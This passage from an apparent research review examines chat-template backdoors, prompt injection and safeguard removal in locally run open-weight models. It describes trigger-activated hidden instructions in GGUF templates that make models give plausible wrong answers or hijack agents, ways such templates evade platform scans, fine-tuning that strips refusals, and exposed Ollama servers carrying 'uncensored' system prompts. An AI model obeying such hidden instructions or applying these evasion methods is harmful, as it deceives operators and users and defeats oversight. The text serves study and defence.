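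According to Edelman and colleagues, the papers behind these proposals report greater resistance to prompt injection but include no tests with imitation special tokens. This omission is important because a model may not use a reliable signal even when it has one. Real special tokens already identify the sender of every message, yet models also rely on wording and appearance. Training would still need examples in which those cues conflict with the role vector or the gap. Separate streams make the distinction harder to ignore, but the model must still learn how much authority to give each stream.

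### Defences that an operator can leave out

All three architectural proposals depend on the software assigning roles correctly. This is a reasonable assumption when the aim is to stop a third party from posing as the user, but on a local machine the operator controls the software. They can give any text the role vector for "system", or put the start of a harmful answer in the assistant's stream. Even a perfectly reliable role signal would then reflect whatever roles the operator chose.

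Defences that run alongside the model have a similar limitation. Jiang and colleagues tested two on Vicuna. The first adds a system prompt and a closing reminder to behave responsibly. Without a template, it lowered the attack success rate, measured by phrase matching, from 90.6% to 23.3%, although a generic prefill still succeeded 78.8% of the time. The second, SafeDecoding, adjusts next-token probabilities using a separately trained expert model. It reduced the rate with ChatML from 52.3% to 5.0% but left the rate without a template at 75.4%. Both could be useful to a company that hosts the model, but a local operator can omit them. The same is true of the test-time prompt in Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, the role probes that detect spoofing, and the header checks of Any-Depth Alignment.

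When an operator writes the whole string and runs no other safeguards, the only protection left is in the model's weights. Of the methods tested here, Jiang and colleagues' training on altered formats, Qi and colleagues' interrupted answers and the staged schedule all provide this protection, so an operator who downloads the resulting model gets the changed behaviour whatever software they use.

Even this protection holds only while the weights stay the same. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that six training steps raised its harmful response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their model with deeper refusals held up better in several such tests but remained vulnerable. They also designed a fine-tuning method that strongly limits changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens in a reply. With this method, training on harmful examples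 led to a harmful response rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can require this method for its customers, but anyone with a local copy of the weights can train without it.

Training on varied formats therefore offers little protection against an operator who retrains the model. It protects better against people who change only the input, and it also helps people who omit the template by accident.

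## Chat templates and system prompts of models in use

A local model's chat template usually comes with the downloaded file, which often comes from someone other than the model's developer. Developers usually publish weights at full precision, and volunteers convert them into compressed copies that ordinary computers can run. The most common format for these copies is GGUF, which stores the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in a single file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, containing 3,130 distinct templates. In everyday use, the format a model receives therefore depends on what distributors put in these files and on the system prompts operators write.

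### Templates with hidden instructions

A chat template is a small program that runs every time the model receives a conversation. It can contain conditions, for example to describe tools only when the operator has supplied some. But a distributor can also use conditions to attack the operator, by adding text that neither the operator nor the user wrote. This doesn't require changing the model's weights.

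Fogel and colleagues tested how reliably this works, using altered templates that added a hidden instruction to the system text whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message. Without the trigger, an altered template produced the same string as the original, so tests on ordinary conversations could not have revealed the change.

The experiment covered eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

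| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital with the original template, but named Sydney when the hidden instruction was active.

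Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect on its own. The largest change in accuracy was six percentage points, for gpt-oss-20b, and most models changed by less than three. These differences presumably come from the wording of the trigger, because without it the model receives the same string under both templates.

Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more consistently. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way, though they do not claim to have shown causation. Training a model on an instruction hierarchy would probably make it more vulnerable to this exploit.

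The researchers also repeated the tests on three of the models in four *inference engines*, programs that load and run a model. On average, success rates differed by less than 5% from those in the engine used for the main tests. This is unsurprising because each engine runs the template in the model file.

Agents were vulnerable too. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction made a Mistral model carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 69%. The rate for Qwen3 8B was only 19%, but its reasoning showed little sign of deliberate resistance. In most of the failed attacks, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. One of AgentDojo's defences against prompt injection made no measurable difference, because it separates tool results from the rest of the text and the hidden instruction was in the system text.

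None of these tests measured whether an altered template weakens refusals. An instruction hidden in the template that relaxed a model's limits would carry the same authority as a permissive system prompt, so its effect might be similar, but the operator would not know about it.

Fogel and colleagues tested whether a template can strengthen refusals. They wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label that text as untrusted. Combined with a safety system prompt, these templates raised the refusal rate for known jailbreaks by an average of 12.5% across seven models. No model refused any of the harmless requests, but these were simple factual questions that even an overcautious model would probably answer.

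### Comparing a template with the original

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest distribution platform for open-weight models, and later removed them. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag them. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, and a template that only adds text to a conversation contains neither.

People can detect such changes more easily than these scans can, because a template is readable text. Pillar Security, which employs some of the study's authors, argues in its summary of the study, *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, that anyone who reads a template can identify added conditions. An operator can find additions by extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the developer published. The most suspicious kind is a condition that adds instructions when the user's message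 contains particular words.

This check has to use the downloaded file. A repository often holds several compressed versions of one model, and *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reported that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file. A distributor could therefore put a clean template in the first file and an altered one in the others.

Comparing templates also produces false alarms, because organisations often customise them for legitimate reasons, such as adding their own system prompt. Fogel and colleagues therefore propose that platforms scan for the combination of features typical of a hidden instruction. Such a scan would have caught the altered files they examined, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the condition. Pillar Security sells a product that detects altered templates, so it has a commercial interest in the problem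 appearing serious.

Pillar Security reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it concerned how the website displays templates and was not a vulnerability. The company planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models. Fogel and colleagues reported in their 2026 study that neither company had committed to a fix.

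Checking a model file only at download may not be enough. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) disclosed a flaw in an NVIDIA tool that let an outsider alter the template of a model already installed on a local server. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that NVIDIA issued a patch. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* found no reports of real attacks using the flaw when it became public.

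### Mismatches without an attacker

Altered templates appear to be rare in practice. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a scan at the data-analysis company Splunk of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. The scan downloaded only the first part of each file, where the template is stored. Removing duplicates and grouping similar entries left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, and none was malicious.

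A few months later, Fogel and colleagues counted about sixty times as many distinct templates, so the two teams must have grouped templates differently. Hodgkinson's review could have missed a disguised condition if the grouping treated its template as a duplicate. The scan is better evidence that obvious hidden instructions were not widespread than that no template had been altered.

Some files contained a template that differed from the one displayed on the model's page. Hodgkinson found that these differences were stylistic or structural and typically arose because the distributor had adapted the model for different software. This suggests that the distributors meant no harm, but it does not show that the models refuse harmful requests as reliably as they would with the displayed template.

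The experiments on borrowed templates suggest that the effect of such a mismatch would vary widely between models. A distributor who simplifies a template by dropping its default system prompt might also unintentionally weaken refusals, since even Vicuna's prompt, which contains no safety instructions, made a difference.

A mismatch can also develop when nobody edits the copy. Developers sometimes revise a template after release, and a GGUF file made before the revision keeps the old version until someone replaces it. The user may notice only that the model behaves slightly oddly.

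Comparing the two templates would reveal this kind of error or a deliberate change, but not how either affects safety. A distributor could measure that effect by sending the same harmful and harmless requests through both templates and comparing the refusal rates. The weights would be identical, so any consistent difference would come from the template.

### System prompts on exposed servers

System prompts are harder to study than templates because operators write them on their own machines and rarely publish them. Some are exposed by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts connections only from the same computer by default, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Ollama does not require a password, so anyone who finds an exposed server can list its models and often read the system prompts stored with them.

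The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet, surveyed these servers for 293 days and published the results in January 2026. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers in 130 countries, most often running models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. At least 201 servers had a standard "uncensored" system prompt that tells the model to drop its safety limits.

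That is about 0.1% of the servers, but SentinelOne calls it a lower bound because many prompts were not visible. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed, and the rate among the rest is unknown. The 7.5% figure also covers a broader category than the count of 201 servers, since a prompt can enable harm without using the standard wording.

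Reuters asked several companies for their views. Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for misuse, but pointed to its safety tools and guide to responsible use. Microsoft said it assesses the risks of self-hosted models before release. Ollama did not respond.

The survey shows that some operators rewrite system prompts to remove safety limits, and the repeated wording suggests that they copy these prompts from one another. The survey does not show how the models responded. Peng and colleagues' role-play prompt hardly lowered Llama-3's safety score, so an "uncensored" prompt may have little effect on some models, though it could be very effective on others. Researchers would have to run the same models with these prompts on their own machines and measure the refusal rates.

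Itach and Luz note that an application can replace the stored system prompt by sending its own with each request. A server with no visible safety instructions may therefore receive them from an application, and one with a harmless stored prompt may receive permissive instructions.

It is also uncertain whether the operator wrote the stored prompt, since anyone who can reach an exposed server can add models with their own prompts. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on securing Ollama, reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 exposed servers in November 2026. Of these, 54.8% showed signs of access by outsiders, such as models loaded from unfamiliar internet addresses. The scan took place after SentinelOne's survey and did not examine the same set of servers, but its results make it risky to assume that the owner chose every visible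 prompt.

The number of servers depends heavily on how researchers count them. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier study, found about 10,600 exposed servers, and around 1,500 of them responded when asked about their purpose or prompt. SentinelOne's much larger total covers every server seen over 293 days. Of these, 36% were observed only once, while the 13% seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. In a percentage of servers, a brief experiment therefore counts as much as a machine that runs all year.

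None of these scans can detect a private machine that keeps Ollama's default settings. Someone who wants harmful answers has good reason to keep their server private, while a careless hobbyist may expose one without noticing. But many private users may never change the system prompt. The share of rewritten prompts could therefore be higher or lower on private machines than on the servers researchers can observe.
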